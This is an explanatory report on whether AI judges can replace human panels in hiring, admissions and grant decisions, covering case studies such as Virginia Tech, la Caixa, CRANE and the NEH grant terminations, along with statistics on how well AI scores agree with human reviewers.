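# Whether AI judges can replace human panels in hiring, admissions and grant decisions

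## AI judges, human panels and what counts as deciding alone

Employers, universities and research funders often have many more applicants than places, and they commonly use panels for important decisions. A panel is two or more people who score the same applications, separately or after discussion, and whose scores the institution combines. In recent years, many institutions have begun to give part of this work to AI judges, which are AI systems that read an application or an interview and return a score, a rank or a verdict. Institutions sometimes treat this output as one opinion among several, and sometimes use it to remove applicants before any person has opened their files.

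Much of the interest in AI judges comes from the number of applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round when it issued its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), already above its previous record of 33,640. In its *Key findings*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles. If two people each spent ten minutes on every application, they would need more than 3,300 hours in total.

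An institution considering replacing a human panel with an AI judge must ask whether the AI may decide alone and what checking that would require. Both answers depend on what "alone" means, which needs to be defined carefully because a person is usually involved somewhere in the process.

### From application to outcome

The ICO describes how automated recruitment usually works in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant sends a CV or answers questions. The employer's system searches for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores or ranks the applicant on what it finds. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. Applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees their application. Employers have to tell applicants about automated decisions, and applicants who think a decision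 is wrong can ask for a person to review it.

Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) describe one such system in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*. Their summer research programme at Purdue University received about 3,000 applications for 2026. Fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average and a personal statement of at least 450 words, cut these to about 1,200. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including initiative and problem solving, using a rubric that described what earned each mark. The prompt also required reasons for and against each score, with excerpts from the statement as evidence. To set how strictly the model scored, the programme coordinator scored about three statements at each of three levels (high, medium and low), and the team adjusted the prompt until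 the model's scores matched the coordinator's. The full run took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

An earlier version of the rubric rewarded "contagious enthusiasm". The team found that the model did much better with things a reader can point to, such as whether the applicant mentions both an interest in science and a motivation to continue in it. This makes a score easier to check, but it also slightly changes what is measured, since mentioning a motivation is easier than having one. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to using language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that criteria are a proxy for what one wants to measure and may miss parts of it.

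Other AI judges have no rubric. Their developers fit a statistical model to past applications so that it reproduces the institution's decisions as closely as possible. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, looked into this for its own hiring in *Examining whether recruitment data can, and should, be used to train AI*. The standard in such a model is whatever earlier shortlisters did, including habits they would not have defended. In an invented case from the ICO's older draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a call centre buys software trained mostly on men's CVs, and the software tends to reject women with similar qualifications. People can at least read a rubric, though how a language model interprets "initiative" still depends on training text that the institution did not choose. The two kinds of judge also overlap, since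 Purdue's few scored examples were human decisions too.

A cut-off or a ranking turns scores into decisions. With a cut-off, each application passes or fails on its own score. A ranking also depends on who else applies, so the same application can win one year and lose the next. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, ranked proposals directly in the trial described in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Its system made more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons between proposals, then ordered them using Elo ratings, the method that ranks chess players.

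### How a panel reaches its score

Panels differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. At NIH, at least three reviewers write critiques of each application and independently score it from 1 to 9. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half, then every member scores those applications and NIH averages the scores (NIH, *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). AHRC (2026), the UK's arts and humanities research funder, forbids averaging. Two or three panellists, known as introducers, score an application before the meeting, and then the whole panel of eight to ten discusses it until they agree on one score. EPSRC, the UK funder for engineering and the physical sciences, mixes the two methods. The introducers' average sets the running order, and the panel then agrees on the final score (EPSRC, *Role of panel meetings in peer review*).

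Averaging the members' scores gives everyone a say but can hide disagreement, since a 2 and an 8 have the same average as two 5s. Discussion reveals the disagreement but also lets a persuasive member sway the others.

Human panels also practise triage, removing some applications before full review. To cope with the number of applications, NIH has cut the share that most panels discuss to 30–35%. But three reviewers still read every application and write critiques of it before any is eliminated, including those in the bottom third.

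### Who decided this case?

An AI judge decides a case alone if its output settles the case and no person with the authority, information and time to change that output considered the case before the outcome took effect. The ICO applies a similar test under UK data protection law in *Meaningful human involvement*, asking whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

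Authority here means the practical power to change a decision. AHRC's executive chair and directors make the final funding decisions from the panel's list, but panellists still have authority because their objections can change whether a proposal is funded. A recruiter who can see a score but cannot override it has no authority, however senior they are. Information means the application itself as well as its score.

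It is harder to say how much time a human must spend on each application, and no source sets a minimum. The Purdue coordinator reviewed about 1,200 scored statements in around four hours, an average of 12 seconds each. Aggarwal and colleagues regard this review as essential, and the quoted excerpts made checking much faster than rereading. But the coordinator started with the highest scores and worked down. If the top 200 applicants got a minute each, the other 1,000 got less than two and a half seconds each, for statements of 500 words or more. A few seconds may be enough for a blank page, but it is hard to call that consideration of an ordinary statement.

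The word "before" in the test means that an appeal does not count as human involvement in the decision. An appeal comes after the rejection has taken effect, so it may correct a mistake but does not change who made the decision. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, also excludes spot checks, because unchecked cases have no human involvement, and the work of designing the system, which happens long before anyone applies.

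An employer could reply that the manager who chose the cut-off made the decision. The ICO accepts this for simple rules, such as a yes-or-no question about the right to work in the UK, which applies a rule people have already made and requires no judgement about the applicant. The argument does not apply to a cut-off on a suitability score, because although a manager may have set the pass mark at 12, only the AI judge decided that the application deserved 11.

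### Five arrangements for 1,000 applications

Suppose a fellowship programme has 1,000 eligible applications for 50 places. It will reject 950 people however it chooses, but the way it chooses affects how many of them are rejected without the consideration that the test requires. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | What people do before outcomes take effect | Rejected after human consideration | Rejected unseen | Cases the AI judge settles alone |
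|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One person scores all 1,000; another reads the 150 where the AI judge's score is far from the first person's | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage with a human check | A staff member considers each of the 800 that the AI judge would remove and restores 30; a panel reads the remaining 230 | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-only rejection, then human selection | A panel reads the 200 that the AI judge lets through | 150 | 800 | 800 |
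| Human sign-off without real consideration | A manager confirms the AI judge's 50 acceptances and 950 rejections in bulk | 0 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Full delegation | Nothing | 0 | 950 | 1,000 |

An AI judge used as a second reader doesn't decide any case, but it reduces the number of readings people have to do. Here they need 1,150, compared with 2,000 for a two-person panel.

Under triage with a human check, the AI decides no applications alone, but only if the reviewer has enough time to check each one. At three minutes each, 800 checks take 40 hours. If the programme allows one four-hour afternoon instead, each applicant gets 18 seconds, and for most of them the reviewer is only signing off on the AI's decision, even if the written procedure requires a full check.

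With AI-only rejection, the AI judge alone decided the outcome for 800 of the 1,000 applicants and made 84% of the rejections, although the programme can truthfully say that people chose every fellow. Whether an AI judge decides alone must therefore be assessed for each applicant, because the answer can differ within one process. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies this difficulty in European data protection law, where a process may have adequate human input in general and still automate the outcome for a subset of people. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thought its most significant point was the related one that a law which looks only at the final decision overlooks how earlier automated steps shape the choices left to whoever makes it.

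Sign-off and full delegation give identical counts, but sign-off puts a person's name to every rejection in the records. The ICO describes a recruiting manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated. The same can happen in the fellowship programme. If its manager carefully reads the 50 recommended applications before confirming the list, a person has considered every winner but none of the 950 rejected applicants.

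### The mistakes that institutions do not see

A false rejection is turning away an applicant who meets the institution's standard, and a false acceptance is letting through one who does not. In a process with several stages, either mistake can happen at each stage.

Suppose the fellowship programme uses AI-only rejection, and 100 of its 1,000 applicants deserve a full reading by the panel. The AI judge passes 80 of them, along with 120 who do not deserve one, and rejects the other 20. The panel will find the 120 false acceptances quickly, because it has to read them. It will then fill 50 places from the 80 good candidates and see no sign of a problem, because nobody reads the 20 applications that were wrongly rejected. The programme could still report that 97.5% of the AI judge's rejections were correct (780 of 800), even though the judge rejected one in five of the deserving applicants.

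False acceptances and false rejections also harm different parties. A false acceptance wastes the panel's time or, if nobody catches it, leaves the institution with a weak employee or a failed project. A false rejection mostly harms the applicant, who goes elsewhere. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had brought them candidates who did better in the final stages and staff who stayed longer, but these reports cover only people the tools let through.

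Rejected applicants could report errors themselves, and the ICO's older draft guidance relies on this. In its example, an employer receives 20,000 applications and uses software that is 99.9% accurate, so about 20 suitable people are wrongly rejected. That figure is actually a maximum, because the 20 errors would include any unsuitable applicants the software accepted. The employer tells applicants that the software removes only those who fail the minimum criteria, and anyone who meets them can object. That can work where the criterion is a degree or a licence, but applicants can't tell whether the software scored them too low for resourcefulness.

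Past decisions do not show how rejected applications would have turned out. Stanford Impact Labs tested its ranking on more than 200 earlier applications and found it as good as human generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the organisation later funded. That was the best measure it had, but it does not show whether the unfunded proposals would have succeeded. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, plans a similar trial of AI assessment against its own past decisions, which will have the same limit. Human panels also make false rejections and seldom learn of them. But when several people have scored the same application, a wide gap between their scores at least marks it as doubtful. The 800 applications that the AI judge removed have no second score to compare, so someone would have to go back and read them to find the 20.

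## How much AI judges decide in hiring, admissions and grants

Institutions that use AI judges usually describe them as help for human reviewers, but that description is more accurate for some than for others. At one US university, an AI judge can at most trigger another human reading of an essay, while at one British research network, an AI judge rejected half the applications before anyone had read them.

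### Why institutions hand over some of the reading

Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 2025. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. The Research on Research Institute collected these figures, and Times Higher Education reported them in *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Applications to UKRI have grown by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. AI writing tools may have contributed, but Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the institute's analysis, think it is too early to say exactly whether or how. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) also points to tighter finances, which leave fewer grants to apply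 for and put researchers under more pressure to win them.

The supply of reviewers is much harder to increase. When the UK's AI Security Institute offered seed grants of up to £200,000, it received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, which then went to an expert panel, and 20 projects won funding. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* cites an estimate that researchers in the US, the UK and China spend over $2 billion worth of their time on peer review each year. Delay is also a problem, and UKRI wants to cut its grant processing times by at least half by 2031.

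These pressures lead to an argument for letting an AI judge reject applications. Reviewers have more applications than they can read properly, and most applicants will lose under any method. Reading the weakest applications in full therefore takes up reviewers' time without changing who wins, so an AI judge that can recognise them should be allowed to reject them.

The argument works best when many applications are clearly weak, which seems to be less and less common. In the institute's figures, 20% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2018, but only 5% did in 2025. Triage that removed only this 5% would save very little reading. If a funder with such a pool wanted its AI judge to remove half the applications, at least nine in ten of the rejected applications would have met the threshold. The AI judge would then be choosing between adequate applications,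 which funders normally leave to panels.

### One human reader and one AI reader

Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before and its fifth record in a row. Two people used to score each essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. For the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025, the university replaced one of the two people with a language model that its researchers had trained and tested. If the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. In its *FAQs*, the university says it made the change for speed and consistency, and to avoid raising application fees.

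This is the second-reader arrangement, and it cannot need more human readings than the old system, which required at least two per essay. If each applicant writes one essay and 20% of the essays get scores more than two points apart, people would do about 69,000 readings instead of at least 115,000. The 20% rate is invented, as the university's announcement does not include one. If every essay got scores that far apart, the total would equal the old minimum.

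Admissions staff still make all final decisions, but the AI reader's score determines whether a second person reads an essay. If a tired reader gives a good essay a 5 and the model gives it a 6, nobody else reads it. Under the old rule, a second person scored every essay. The narrower trigger makes up for some of this lost reading, provided the human reader scores the essay before seeing the AI's score.

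Two other US universities use AI to give their human readers more information about applicants. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used it to produce data about applicants' essays and school transcripts, while trained staff evaluate every application. At Caltech, applicants who submit a research project answer an AI interviewer's questions about it on video, and people review the recordings.

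### Flagging weak proposals for people to check

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses triage with a human check for its main biomedical programme, which offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. Three algorithms, trained on applications that won in earlier years, flag the proposals that seem least likely to succeed. Two people check the flagged proposals and can restore any of them before the foundation rejects the rest. *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, Briefly's summary of a report in Nature, gives the 2025 figures used to calculate the percentages below.

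| Stage | Proposals | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 714 | 100% |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 122 | 17.1% |
| Restored by the two checkers | 46 | 6.4% |
| Rejected after the check | 76 | 10.6% |
| Sent to specialists for peer review | 638 | 89.4% |
| Funded | 34 | 4.8% |

The checkers overruled 46 of the 122 flags, or 38%, which saved those proposals from rejection at this stage. This is good evidence that they considered the proposals, since people who merely sign off on a machine's output would overrule it far less often. Science|Business, in *Risks and benefits of AI screening research grant proposals*, describes the model as screening out about one in six applications. That matches the share the AI judge flagged in 2025, but the foundation rejected closer to one in nine at this stage.

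The overrule rate doesn't show whether the checkers were right. Ms Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation says it is removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", yet its own checkers thought more than a third of the flagged proposals deserved a full review. It would help to know how many of the 46 restored proposals were among the 34 winners. If any were, the AI judge acting alone would have denied a winner its grant. If none were, the check did not change who won that year, although it still got 46 applicants a specialist review.

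The check also uses up some of the time the AI judge saves. If three specialists would have reviewed each proposal and both checkers looked at every flagged one, the foundation avoided 228 specialist reviews (76 × 3) but required 244 checks (122 × 2). This is worthwhile if a check is much quicker than a review, or if checkers are easier to find than specialists. The second reason may matter more to "la Caixa", because Bouzón-Arnáiz says good reviewers are hard to find and will refuse if the workload is too large.

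### CRANE's rejected half

CRANE is a cybersecurity research network led by Oxford University, with £6 million from EPSRC, as ITPro reported in *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June 2026 it invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, offering up to £50,000 per project from a total of about £580,000. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would decide the final ranking.

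In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them. A human panel then selected from the rest. This process may have been consistent with the wording of the call, since the panel could still rank every proposal it received. But no reviewer is accountable for the review of a proposal that nobody reads, and few applicants would have understood "initial assessment" to mean that software could reject their proposal.

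The AI triage also took over work that the call had given to the panel. CRANE had said the panel would identify unfundable proposals and consider the balance of topics across the projects it supported. But the panel saw only half the proposals, so it could balance topics only within that half. If the AI judge had marked down most proposals on robot security, for example, the panel might have concluded that few people had applied to work on it.

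The small size of CRANE's grants was a good reason for a lighter review, but not for having no human reader at all. Several hours of expert time is a lot for a £10,000 project, the smallest size in the call. But CRANE limited even its largest proposals to 4,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute can finish in 16 minutes, and its smallest to 1,500. One quick human reading of each proposal would have taken little time compared with what applicants spent writing it, preparing budgets and getting their institutions' signatures.

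After criticism from academics, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, as Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no result of the reassessment, although the projects were supposed to start between October and December. Funders rarely have human scores for proposals that an AI judge rejected, and the new review could provide them. These scores will be most useful if the reviewers do not know which proposals the AI rejected.

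### Humanities grants and a one-line question

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon noted in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it was the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history. Officials used an AI judge to help choose which grants to cancel.

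The officials came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, and were looking for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. The American Historical Association, one of the organisations that sued, lists the prompt among the court exhibits in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.

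A former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI in the prompts and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term, the Miami Herald reported. The words "at all" made the question even broader, because a single passing mention could be enough for a yes. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge cited cancelled projects unrelated to the officials' stated goals, including one to transcribe Greek and Latin texts and another to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts.

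People took part at several points. NEH staff had separately rated the grants' DEI involvement as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox made a list of search keywords, such as "tribal" and "equality". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, cancelled the grants, and the letters went out in his name. But *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, from SDNY Blog, reports that the court found DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the selection. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, from PBS News, adds that only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden escaped the cuts.

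The NEH terminations most closely match the arrangement in which humans sign off without real consideration, though the match is not exact. ChatGPT labelled fewer grants than the NEH terminated, so the labels in Fox's spreadsheet cannot account for every termination. Officials had also decided in advance what kinds of grants they wanted to cut. The AI judge let them quickly apply that policy to more than a thousand projects, with a reason of about 20 words for each, and for many grants it seems to have replaced human reading of the file.

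On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting grants for their viewpoints, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by singling out work about race, ethnicity or sex. Also, Congress had not authorized DOGE to select grants for termination. McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, and the NEH has begun to restore the grants.

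None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if officials had read every file in full and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons. The judge criticised the use of AI in place of individual review and rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, she compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who blamed the devil for her misbehaviour. Her comparison is a warning to institutions that hope to blame their software, but the ruling does not prohibit funders from using AI judges.

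### What is known about employers

Hiring is harder to place among the five arrangements because employers seldom publish figures like those "la Caixa" has released. The ICO's account of automated recruitment does not show how often employers reject applicants before a recruiter sees their applications. More detail may come from lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US jobseeker alleges that a supplier's screening software discriminated against him.

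Surveys that ask employers whether they use AI in hiring cannot measure how much the AI decides. An employer that uses it to write job adverts would answer yes, and so would one that lets it reject 90% of applicants. Even a question about automatic rejection would miss some cases. Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 applications without rejecting any. The recruiter reads from the top, finds ten people to interview after 60 applications, and stops. The employer could truthfully say that its software never rejects anyone, but the other 440 applicants lost because of their rank, and no person read their applications.

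Placing an employer among the five arrangements requires knowing how many applications people opened before the outcomes took effect, how long they spent on those the software ranked low, and how often they overruled it. Many recruitment systems could probably produce these numbers from their logs.

### Saving reviewers' time in other ways

UKRI announced its plans for grant assessment on 10 September 2026, the day before CRANE had expected to tell its applicants the results. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". Of the eight measures UKRI is introducing from October, only one uses AI to assess applications, and it starts with the trial on past applications described earlier. Most of the others are meant to reduce the work or share it out differently.

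UKRI will test triage in which its own staff can reject some applications at the start. This resembles what CRANE did, except that a person considers each application before rejecting it. UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which people who apply to a funding call review each other's proposals. The supply of reviewers then grows with the number of applications. The weakness is that applicants are judging their rivals, so a funder has to make sure the process doesn't reward them for marking others down.

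UKRI will also limit the number of applications more often. In one recent doctoral training competition, each research organisation could lead only one application. Such limits save the funder a great deal of reading, but Salmon describes a warning in an earlier evaluation for UKRI that they move the burden of selection to universities, which may have less experience of it and may introduce more bias. A university could use an AI judge to make its internal choice, and the funder would never see the rejected proposals.

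Funders can also award larger and longer grants, which means running fewer competitions, but each applicant then loses more when rejected. Interviews for higher-risk awards help confirm that applicants understand what they have submitted, but take extra staff time.

Rees and Wilsdon would give AI a larger role. They expect reviewers to face so many good proposals that their choices become largely arbitrary, and they want funders to pay more attention to researchers' records and teams. They suggest that AI could compare publications, collaborations and careers, then help draw up a shortlist. This would give the AI judge evidence beyond the proposal, which another AI may have written. But the AI judge alone would decide to reject the applicants left off the shortlist, unless a person considered them first.

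Rees also expects the pressure to increase. AI agents can already gather information and work with little supervision, and he told Times Higher Education, in *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, that they will write and submit applications by themselves, so the cost of producing another "falls to zero". If so, faster reviewing will help funders only temporarily, because a funder that doubles its reviewing capacity will be as overloaded as before once applications double too. Limits on applications would still work because they control the number directly. Distributed peer review might also work, as long as the applicants do the reviewing themselves.

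## Agreement between AI judges and human panels

Institutions that test an AI judge usually compare its scores with those of people who have read the same applications. Supporters of replacing panels often argue that if the AI judge agrees with panel members as well as they agree with each other, its scores are as good as another member's. Institutions already trust panels whose members partly disagree, and they would accept another member's scores. On this argument, they should therefore accept the AI judge's scores and do without the panel.

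An AI judge that matches one panel member might be able to replace that member, but this doesn't show that it can replace the whole panel. Institutions use several people because their combined score is better than any one person's. How much better depends on how closely the members agree.

### Measuring agreement

Correlation measures how closely two judges' scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The grant studies below use Spearman's version, which compares how two judges rank the applications. It ignores how harsh the judges are, so a judge who marks every application two points lower than a colleague does can still have a correlation of 1 with that colleague. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but with a fixed cut-off the harsher judge would reject more applicants.

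Kappa compares the actual scores or verdicts and corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If a panel rejects 95% of applicants and an AI judge rejects all of them, they agree in 95% of cases, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Weighted kappa, for scales such as 1 to 6, also counts larger gaps as greater disagreement. With the usual squared weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

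Inter-rater reliability is the general term for how far separate judges give the same application the same score or rank. A simple measure of it is r, the average correlation between two judges. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the formula, each score has two parts. One is common to all the judges and accounts for a share r of the variation in scores. The other is specific to the individual judge, might come from personal taste or a hurried reading, and accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k scores leaves the common part unchanged, but the individual parts partly cancel out, so their contribution to the variation shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The common part's share is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the formula rearranged. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.5, for example, the average of three judges' scores has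 a reliability of 0.75, meaning that the averages from two separate panels of three would correlate at 0.75.

### Scores for 2,267 UK grant applications

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI judges agree with UKRI's reviewers and panellists on applications to four open calls in 2023, two from EPSRC and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Expert reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6. The better-scoring ones went to panellists, who gave their own scores from 0 to 10 before meeting. Six language models then scored all the applications against the funders' published criteria.

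The best AI judge was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. The team gave it each application ten times, with slightly different instructions, and averaged the scores. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with the reviewers' average scores was higher, at 0.26, but these are easier to match because an average of several reviewers is less noisy than one reviewer's score.

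The first two rows below come from the study, and the others are calculated from them. The "shared view" is the average score that a very large group of similar people would give.

| | Reviewers | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Correlation between the model and one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Reliability of the average of three people | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| One person's correlation with the shared view | 0.49 | 0.62 |
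| The model's correlation with the shared view | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of three people's average with the shared view | 0.70 | 0.81 |

One person's correlation with the shared view is the square root of r, which for reviewers is √0.242, or 0.49. (The reliability of three reviewers is also 0.49, by coincidence.) The model's correlation with a reviewer equals its correlation with the shared view multiplied by the reviewer's. Dividing the model's unrounded correlation with a reviewer, 0.186, by 0.492 therefore gives its correlation with the shared view, 0.38.

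The model was somewhat worse than one reviewer and much worse than the average of three. To match that average, an AI judge working alone would need a correlation of 0.70 with the reviewers' shared view, which means about 0.34 with individual reviewers. Reviewers correlate with each other at only 0.24, so an AI judge that agreed with them as well as they agree among themselves would still be a poor replacement for the panel.

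The model looks more useful as one of three reviewers. On the same assumptions, the average of two reviewers has a correlation of 0.62 with the shared view. Adding a third person raises this to 0.70, while adding the model instead raises it to 0.66, about half as much. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using the model this way, and also to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection and to check for bias. A funder would have to rescale the model's scores before averaging, because they varied less than half as much as the reviewers' scores and would otherwise have little effect.

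These calculations assume that reviewers are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated to each other's or the model's. The panellists' figures need more caution because panellists, unlike the model, had read the reviewers' scores and comments, so some of their agreement came from reading the same reviews. They also scored only applications that had passed the first round, and correlations are usually lower when applications are closer in quality.

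Human reviewers also agree only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.24. At that level, it would take 13 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and De Vries of about 4,000 social science proposals, in which the correlation between reviewers was also about 0.2.

There are good reasons to think an AI judge could do better than Gemma did. Gemma received only the sections on each project's vision and approach, while reviewers could also consider the team and the budget. UKRI required the researchers to work in a secure system without internet access, so they tested only small and medium-sized open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. It is unclear how much a larger model would help. Larger versions of Gemma generally did better than the smallest one, but Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) note in *Can small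 and reasoning large language models score journal articles* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Gemma 3 27B had all shown moderate correlations with expert scores for journal articles.

### Swedish fellowships and planted flaws

A smaller study, Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), found a wider gap between AI and people. It used 142 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The AI judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the best result was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B. In the 26 cases where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, the correlation between the panels' scores was 0.62. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.81. It also measures agreement between whole panels, which should be higher than agreement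 between individual reviewers.

The AI judges did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns rather than real evaluations.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested which flaws an AI judge detects. They took six computer science proposals written for EPSRC and designed 42 ways to introduce a flaw, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of acronyms. The AI judge, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, detected only 21% of the flaws. It did best on proposals altered so that they did not fit the call, detecting about 41% of those flaws, but it detected only about 6% of flaws in clarity. It never detected the missing explanations of acronyms, although experienced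 EPSRC reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms in the original proposals.

The AI judge was also inconsistent. When it read a whole proposal at once, only about 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between proposals, and most of the rest was noise between repeated readings. Reading the proposal in sections raised the 14% to 50%. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the scores from ten whole-proposal readings would raise it to about 62%. But averaging only makes the judge more consistent with itself, and won't help if the judge overlooks missing explanations every time.

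The evidence from hiring and admissions is thinner. The team at Purdue adjusted its model to match one coordinator's scores on about nine statements, which cannot show whether a second coordinator would have agreed with the first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) examines the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official committee and an AI judge marked exam answers written by language models, and their marks often diverged. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of applications to use physics equipment in which correlations between AI and expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. Because results vary this much, an institution can't assume that agreement found elsewhere will hold for its own applications.

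### A test for replacing a human judge

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when an AI judge may replace a person. They designed it for research data, where "annotators" label or score items, but it can be applied to applications in five steps:

1. At least three people and the AI judge score the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 applications.
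2. Set one person aside. For each application, see whether the AI judge or this person came closer to the scores of the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of applications on which the AI judge was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the AI judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a statistical test (a paired t-test) to check whether the AI judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the AI judge beats that person.
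5. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the fact that several tests are more likely to produce a lucky win. The AI judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

An institution that cares only about the order of applicants can use ranks instead of scores.

The margin ε gives the AI judge an advantage because the AI is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are untrained. The margin can let a worse judge win. Suppose an expert is at least as close as the AI judge on 60% of applications, and the AI judge is at least as close as the expert on 48%. With 100 applications, the AI judge fails to beat the expert because the result is too uncertain. With 1,000 applications and the same percentages, it wins, although the expert was clearly better.

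Such an advantage may suit researchers who save money on labelling and can tolerate a few more errors. In selection, the institution keeps the savings, but much of the harm from errors falls on rejected applicants. Calderon and colleagues say that users should justify their margin, and that the consequences of mistakes can be part of the justification. If an institution can reject someone based on the AI judge's score, a margin much above zero is hard to justify.

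The test compares the AI judge with one person at a time, so passing it shows only that the AI judge can stand in for one person. To test whether it can replace a panel of three, an institution could check whether its scores agree with a second panel's scores as well as the first panel's average does. This requires six human scores per application, but only for a sample of applications.

The test also requires the same people to score many of the same applications, which seldom happens in grant review, where each proposal usually goes to different experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's score and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the AI judge passes if the test shows that the judge raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often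 enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them from hiring, admissions or grants. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 with at least one prompt, far more than most of the smaller models. But with the standard prompt, no model passed on a dataset about persuasion. There, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is worrying for anyone scoring personal statements or proposals, which are written to persuade.

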